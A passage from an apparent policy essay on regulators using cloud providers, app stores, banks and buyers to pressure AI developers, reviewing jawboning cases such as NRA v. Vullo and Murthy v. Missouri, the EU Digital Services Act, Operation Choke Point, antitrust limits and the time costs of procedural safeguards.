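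But the Pentagon had suppliers ready to take the work on terms it would accept. A buyer that wants stricter safety needs a developer that will give auditors more access or report incidents faster. If no leading developer will, easy switching mostly helps customers get lower prices and better models. A developer that is short of computing power can also sell a departing customer's share of it to someone else and lose very little.

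Buyers would have more influence if many of them asked for the same thing. A state government could put one incident-reporting clause in all its AI contracts, require its contractors to use the same clause when they buy AI for state work, and invite other states to copy the wording. The clause could suspend new purchases from a developer when a regulator formally finds that it has concealed an incident, so individual hospitals and councils wouldn't have to investigate OpenAI themselves. California's attorney general can't write these contracts, but the governor's purchasing officials can, and they can start asking for the clause without a new law.

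## Who holds private enforcers to account

A state purchasing office that stops buying from an AI developer answers to auditors, voters and courts. If Apple removes the developer's app or Amazon stops renting it chips, the developer's only recourse may be a contract that Apple or Amazon drafted. Most people accept this when a company is choosing its customers, but it is harder to accept when a regulator has enlisted the company to do something the regulator couldn't lawfully do itself.

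### When officials act through a company

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to act against someone else. American courts still judge it by a 1963 case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*. A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of books it considered bad for young people. The commission couldn't ban a book or punish anyone, but in its notices it mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions and said that the local police had the lists. A police officer also visited to check what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. The publishers sued and won, because the distributor had reasonably felt threatened and so hadn't complied voluntarily.

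The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) is closer to networked escalation. Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that supervises banks and insurers. She was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members, and some of it was illegal. The NRA alleged that she met executives of Lloyd's of London in February 2018, two weeks after a school shooting in Florida, and told them her agency would be less interested in their unrelated infractions if they stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their dealings with the NRA and manage the "reputational risks". Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA in May.

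Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed that the allegations were true. It held unanimously that they described a First Amendment violation. An official may condemn the NRA and try hard to persuade companies to stop doing business with it, but she may not say anything that a company could reasonably take as a threat of government action if her purpose is to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook other breaches can be as coercive as a threat.

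To decide whether an official persuaded or coerced a company, lower courts look at her wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. The Congressional Research Service notes that judges admit the line isn't always clear.

Vullo pointed out that the insurance was illegal. The Supreme Court replied that she could pursue the violations, but not as a way of punishing the NRA's views. An attorney general could make the same mistake with an AI developer. Suppose OpenAI misses the deadline for filing an incident report in the same month that it campaigns against a state bill. The attorney general can sue over the late report. But if he offers to drop an unrelated case against Microsoft in exchange for Microsoft cutting off OpenAI, OpenAI could argue that he was really targeting the campaign.

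Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the ruling but added that coercing a third party doesn't by itself violate the First Amendment, since enforcing any law involves coercion. The pressure must also censor someone or punish them for speaking. A regulator who quietly pressures a cloud provider over a developer's late report may therefore not violate the First Amendment. The developer would need another argument, such as a lack of legal authority, which helped defeat Defense Secretary Hegseth's order to contractors.

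The NRA's win brought it no damages from Vullo. The case went back to the Second Circuit, which held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2025) that she had qualified immunity. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. On 23 February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

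Most people who suspect jawboning don't get that far, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows why. Two states and five social-media users alleged that federal officials had pushed platforms such as Facebook and Twitter to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Court held, six to three, that none of them had standing, the right to bring the case. They would have had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular user. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before the officials contacted them.

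The plaintiff with the strongest case, a health activist named Jill Hines, could perhaps trace some of Facebook's restrictions to the White House. But most of the pressure had stopped by the time she sued, and she wanted a court order against future pressure. Even if she had won, Facebook could have chosen to keep the same policies.

In networked escalation, a regulator does best with partners who already have a motive to act, but that motive makes it harder for the target to prove that the state was involved.

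### ICEBlock and Eyes Up

On 2 October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News that day, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app." Apple cited safety risks it had learned about from law enforcement. Eight days earlier, a gunman had fired on an ICE office in Dallas, and officials said he had looked up apps that track ICE agents.

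The app's creator, Joshua Aaron, sued Bondi and other officials in December. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* summarises the arguments. The government says that Aaron merely assumes its criticism caused the removal and hasn't separated the effect of that criticism from Apple's own reasons. Aaron replies that Bondi publicly took credit for the removal, and that he gave up an Android version after officials warned that he was under investigation. Both sides had finished their written arguments by late April 2026, but the docket showed no ruling in mid-November.

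A similar case in Chicago moved faster. Apple had also removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations, and Facebook had taken down a group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland". Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, explains why Judge Jorge Alonso ruled for their creators in April. Both companies had reviewed the material and allowed it, then changed their minds immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials boasted about the result. Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had also hinted at prosecutions. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked this kind of evidence that government pressure caused the removals.

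Alonso's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* barred the officials from taking any action, "formal or informal", to press Facebook to suppress the group. On 12 November the government agreed to make the ban permanent, according to *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*, an announcement by FIRE, the free-speech organisation that brought the case.

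But the judge couldn't order Apple or Facebook to restore anything, because they have their own right to decide what to carry. Apple hasn't conceded that it gave in to pressure. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) reports that in September Apple still maintained the removals were necessary for safety. Apple may be sincere, although the guideline it cited against Eyes Up bans "mean-spirited" content, and it had approved the app two months earlier.

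Goldman asks what would have happened if Bondi and Noem had only posted a thank-you note to the two companies, and the case would have been much harder to win. The law works best against officials who boast about their role, so a regulator could probably get away with a discreet phone call.

A regulator who acts openly can avoid most of the trouble. San Francisco's city attorney did this with the nudify apps. He put his demands to Apple and Google in writing, and the companies could have refused and argued their case before a judge.

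### Punishment without reasons or appeal

Even when no official is involved, a supplier can impose a severe penalty almost overnight. Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon told Parler on a Saturday that it would stop hosting the site late on Sunday. Amazon said it had been reporting violent posts to Parler for weeks and that Parler couldn't keep up. Parler asked a federal court to restore the service. The judge refused, partly because the contract let Amazon immediately suspend a customer that was in breach. The site was down for about five weeks.

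Amazon's standard cloud terms also let the company end an agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Apple's developer agreement lets Apple stop distributing an app with or without cause, though developers can appeal to Apple's own review board. A frontier developer that spends billions on cloud services will have negotiated better terms, but a start-up usually has to accept the standard ones.

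The EU's Digital Services Act gives developers more protection. A hosting company that restricts a customer over content that is illegal or breaks its terms must send a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts and the law or contract term it relied on, and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms above a certain size must also accept free complaints for at least six months after the decision, and can't leave the outcome entirely to software. An unhappy user can then go to an independent dispute body, although its ruling doesn't bind the platform.

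The Act's protections for an AI developer depend heavily on which third party is punishing it:

| Third party | Duty to give reasons | Duty to hear complaints | Outside dispute body |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Yes, for decisions about content | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud provider | Yes, for decisions about content | Usually no | Usually no |
| Payment company, insurer or chip supplier | No | No | No |
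| Investor or business customer | No | No | No |

A cloud provider usually has no duty to hear complaints because it supplies infrastructure and doesn't spread its customers' content to the public. It may also not have to give reasons if it cuts off a developer's access to chips over a missed reporting deadline, since that isn't a decision about content. The Act therefore gives developers the least protection against cloud providers, even though few third parties could hurt them more.

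Appeals seem to catch mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, overturned more than three-quarters of roughly 1,500 platform decisions in its first year. Many of those were default rulings, made because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed post, and people with hopeless cases probably didn't appeal. The figure is therefore too high to use as a general error rate, but it suggests that platform mistakes aren't rare.

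One can object that an ordinary shop doesn't owe its customers a hearing, and that a developer agreed to the contract. Warnings also give violators time to prepare. Unit 8200 had time to copy its recordings to another cloud because Microsoft's investigation was public.

This objection is persuasive when a small supplier acts on its own judgment. It is much weaker when a regulator has asked for the penalty or the developer has no alternative supplier, because the supplier is then doing a public job. A hearing can also come after the penalty. A provider could suspend a dangerous system at once, explain its decision within a day and hear an appeal that week.

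### Cutting off honest customers too

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which targeted fraudulent merchants by pressing the banks and payment processors that handled their money. It sent more than 50 subpoenas, and some of the recipients had behaved badly. Four Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, agreed to pay $1.2 million after prosecutors alleged that it had ignored obvious signs of fraud by merchants, many of whom offered payday loans (small, expensive loans that fall due within weeks).

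The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had meanwhile published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk. The list included both Ponzi schemes and lawful businesses such as coin dealers and sellers of ammunition and tobacco. Payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts without accusing them of anything. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. Its inspector general later concluded that the agency had played only a small part in Choke Point, but that some officials had tried to discourage banks from serving payday lenders. The Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

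A bank can easily decide to drop honest customers without prejudice against them. Suppose it has 100 merchants of one type and earns $2,000 a year from each. Two are frauds that will each cost it $150,000 in penalties, but the bank doesn't know which two.

| The bank's choice | Income | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 | $200,000 | $300,000 in penalties | Loses $100,000 |
| Investigate each for $3,000 and keep the 98 honest ones | $196,000 | $300,000 in checks | Loses $104,000 |
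| Drop all 100 | Nothing | Nothing | Breaks even |

The bank drops all of them, and 98 honest merchants lose their accounts.

Something like this happened to Somali families in February 2015, when Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of money transfer companies after its regulator criticised its controls against money laundering. By some estimates, the bank had handled well over half of the money transfers from the United States to Somalia. The US Government Accountability Office later surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated in 2018 that 80% had closed accounts over money-laundering risk in the previous few years. It estimated that a similar share limited or refused accounts for types of customer that attract regulators' attention. Some of those closures were presumably right, since the law is meant to make banks drop money launderers.

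In "Defunding Controversial Industries", Kunal Sachdeva and colleagues measured how Choke Point affected companies in the targeted industries. Banks under pressure cut their lending to these companies and often ended the relationship. But most of the companies borrowed from other banks on similar terms, and the researchers found no change in their investment or performance. Access to other banks protected the honest companies, but it also undermined the pressure. A regulator that relies on cloud providers to press an AI firm faces the same problem, because the firm may find another provider.

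Overly cautious suppliers would hurt the wrong AI companies. If a law made cloud providers liable for their customers' safety breaches, a provider might refuse a university laboratory or a start-up whose business doesn't cover the cost of checking it. The provider would keep a frontier developer, whose business is profitable enough to cover extensive checks and legal fees. Similarly, many small image apps disappeared from the app stores while Grok remained.

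A regulator can reduce this by naming the company that broke the law instead of publishing a list of risky types. It can also promise that a provider who took reasonable steps won't be liable if a customer deceives it, along the lines Kraakman suggested for employers. Such a promise lets a few more bad customers through, but that seems better than closing the market to every newcomer.

Vague standards do the most damage. Banks could not tell from Vullo's letters about "reputational risks" how much contact with the NRA was too much. In 2025 the federal bank regulators began removing reputational risk from their supervision because they thought it had encouraged banks to shun lawful businesses.

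### Enforcers that compete with their targets

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding tool, had to its Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive complained of getting less than five days' notice. News reports said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic sold its own coding tool. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Nobody claimed that Windsurf was unsafe, but if a regulator had been asking for the same cutoff on safety grounds, outsiders would have struggled to tell whose interests it served.

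Apple is often suspected of removing apps to protect its own products. Rave, an app for watching videos with friends, is suing Apple for removing it from the App Store, and Apple's own SharePlay feature does much the same thing. Law360's *App Co. Asks Court Not To Let Apple 'Drag' It Across Country* reports that the companies are still fighting over where to hold the case, which Rave wants to keep in New Jersey and Apple wants to move to California. Apple may have had good reasons for the removal, but a developer that competes with the enforcer will doubt them, and so will its users.

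Google, Amazon and Microsoft build AI models and also rent computing power to other developers, so they have a conflict of interest when asked to penalize those developers. A regulator can limit this conflict by deciding itself whether a developer broke the law, and asking the cloud provider only to carry out a penalty the regulator has set in advance. The provider could still enforce the penalty too eagerly against a competitor, but it couldn't make up the violation.

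Rivals can also break competition law by acting together. American courts have long been suspicious of joint refusals to deal, in which companies agree not to trade with someone. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of its members' designs, and ran its own inspections and tribunals. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) the Supreme Court ruled against the guild, calling it an "extra-governmental agency", and said that the boycott would be unlawful even if copying the designs were illegal.

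A good purpose isn't much of a defence either. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Cloud providers who privately agreed to boycott a reckless developer could expect both rulings to be cited against them.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) connects competition law with fair procedure. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, depended on private telephone lines to members of the exchange. The exchange told its members to disconnect him, gave him no notice, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken competition law. The exchange's power under federal law to discipline its members might have excused a boycott after a fair process, but not one without notice, reasons or a chance to reply. In 1985 the Court made clear that a lack of procedure doesn't make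 every joint refusal to deal illegal. Courts now often weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, and are strictest when the companies control something that a rival needs, as the three largest cloud providers plainly do.

The Choke Point study suggests that pressure fails unless suppliers that can replace one another act together. American states can place the same legal duty on every supplier. They can also authorise conduct that federal competition law would otherwise forbid, if state policy clearly calls for it and officials actively supervise it. California could use this power to coordinate suppliers, but informal phone calls from the attorney general's office wouldn't be enough.

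### The circle of guardians

Any system of enforcement raises the question of who supervises the enforcers. Adding another supervisor doesn't resolve it, because that supervisor needs supervision too. If a ministry supervises the regulator and parliament supervises the ministry, someone still has to supervise parliament.

Braithwaite proposes arranging the guardians in a circle, so that each holds the others to account. Courts, ombudsmen, audit offices, industry bodies, ministers and NGOs can all belong. If they fail to correct an abuse, the circle widens to include more guardians. Each needs to be independent enough that the others can't dominate it, and capable enough to stop the others from abusing their power.

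The Chicago case is a fair example. The attorney general pressed Apple, a non-profit sued her, and a judge restrained her. Separately, a lawmaker asked Apple to explain itself. These checks worked against the government, which accepted a permanent order, but worked badly against Apple, which answered the lawmaker's questions a year after the removals and didn't have to do anything else.

A circle also needs members who disagree. Braithwaite warns that enforcers who share a goal may go unchecked, because none of them has a reason to object when another goes too far. Campaigners, state attorneys general, journalists and payment companies all wanted to stop sexual deepfakes, and hardly any of them had a reason to defend the innocent pictures of real people that Civitai banned along with the abusive ones. Enforcers who own shares in the developer have the opposite problem, since they may all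 prefer to do nothing.

Braithwaite concedes that guardians tend to be weaker in developing countries, which have less money for courts, auditors and NGOs. This is a problem for networked escalation because regulators look for partners when they are weak, and the bodies that should restrain those partners are often weak in the same countries.

Anne-Marie Slaughter, who wrote *A New World Order* (2004), takes the stricter view that only states can legitimately organise such networks. Officials answer to voters, legislatures and courts, whereas Apple's executives answer to its shareholders and a campaign group answers mostly to its donors.

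Braithwaite thinks Slaughter's view asks too much of people whose state is a tyranny or barely functions, because they would have to wait for a better government before acting against a company that abuses them. If democracy can also grow in NGOs, workplaces and professional bodies, they can start now. Slaughter's view would also make the human-rights NGO in Braithwaite's example illegitimate, because it builds its own coalition against a company when the government won't help.

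Recent American cases support parts of both positions. The Pentagon and the attorney general belonged to an elected government, yet judges found that they had misused, or probably misused, private companies against people whose speech they disliked. State leadership therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is legitimate. But Anthropic and the creator of Eyes Up could sue the government for violating the First Amendment, a claim they didn't have against a private company. Slaughter seems right about penalties that a target can't escape, such as the loss of most of its computing power, because someone ought to be answerable for them in court. An NGO that publishes evidence and urges customers to leave needs much less permission.

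The British legal scholar Julia Black gives a reason why neither answer will satisfy everyone. Her "Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes" (2008) examines regulation that has many centres and no single authority in charge. A regulator in such a system is legitimate only so far as the people around it accept its right to govern them, and they accept it on different grounds. Some ask whether it follows the law and fair procedure. Others care about democratic control, the justice of its aims, or whether it gets results.

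These demands can conflict, so a regulator that satisfies one group may lose another's support. If Apple removed a dangerous AI app within an hour, the victims would probably approve because the removal worked. The developer would object that it had no hearing, and voters might wonder who had put Apple in charge. Black doesn't think a better organisational structure can remove such conflicts. A regulator has to decide which demand to put first, and in enforcement the choice is usually between fair procedure and speed.

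### What safeguards cost in time

Suppose California's attorney general wants a cloud provider to halve a developer's training capacity because the developer concealed an incident. A reasonable set of safeguards might look like this, with invented but realistic periods:

| Safeguard | How it would work | Delay before the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The attorney general formally finds a breach of a named law, after giving the developer two weeks to reply | 14 days |
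| Published request | He posts the request and the provider's answer online | None |
| Proportionate steps | The provider gives a week's warning, then refuses new orders for two weeks | 21 days |
| Appeal | An independent body rules before the cut takes effect | 10 days |
| Expiry | The request lapses after four weeks unless he renews it | None |

The total is 45 days, half of a 90-day training run. Hearing the appeal while the provider is already refusing new orders would save 10 days. Waiting five or six weeks is tolerable if a developer hid a report, but it would be far too long if the developer's agents were breaking into hospitals.

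An emergency route could therefore reverse the order. The provider would cut the capacity immediately, the attorney general would state his legal basis within a day, and the appeal body would rule within three days. If the decision was wrong, the developer would lose a few days of training. Officials could call everything an emergency, so the attorney general should have to show an immediate risk of serious harm.

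The legal basis is the most important of these safeguards, because without it nobody can tell whether a penalty fits the breach or what an appeal is about. The Digital Services Act already requires a legal basis when an authority orders a platform to act against illegal content. The authority must identify itself, cite the law, explain why the content is illegal and describe how to challenge the order. Finding a breach takes time, but the attorney general would need most of the same evidence to sue.

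Publishing a request doesn't itself cause delay, but it warns the developer, who may move its work to another provider. Keeping the request secret avoids this but makes abuse much easier. A compromise is to let the attorney general delay publication for up to 30 days if he gives his reasons to a judge. Publication also helps enforcement because it shows other developers what happens to a company that conceals an incident. Other developers couldn't learn from Apple's warning to xAI because it was private.

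Responsive regulation recommends proportionate steps, but they cause the longest delay in the table. Enforcers could reasonably skip the warning stage for a developer with a record of broken promises.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent for sanctions that expire. If a hosting service keeps breaking the Act in a way that threatens people's lives or safety, a court can temporarily block access to it, normally for four weeks at a time. The regulator must first give those affected at least two weeks to comment. But renewing a sanction takes up officials' time, and a developer may try to wait out the four weeks.

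A company that penalizes a developer at a government's request can leave the penalty in place after the request expires. Apple could keep Eyes Up out of its store even after the government promised to stop pressing Apple. An expiry date on the request therefore isn't enough. The rule should also require a company that acted on an official request to restore the service when the request expires, or else give the developer its own reasons for refusing and hear an appeal.
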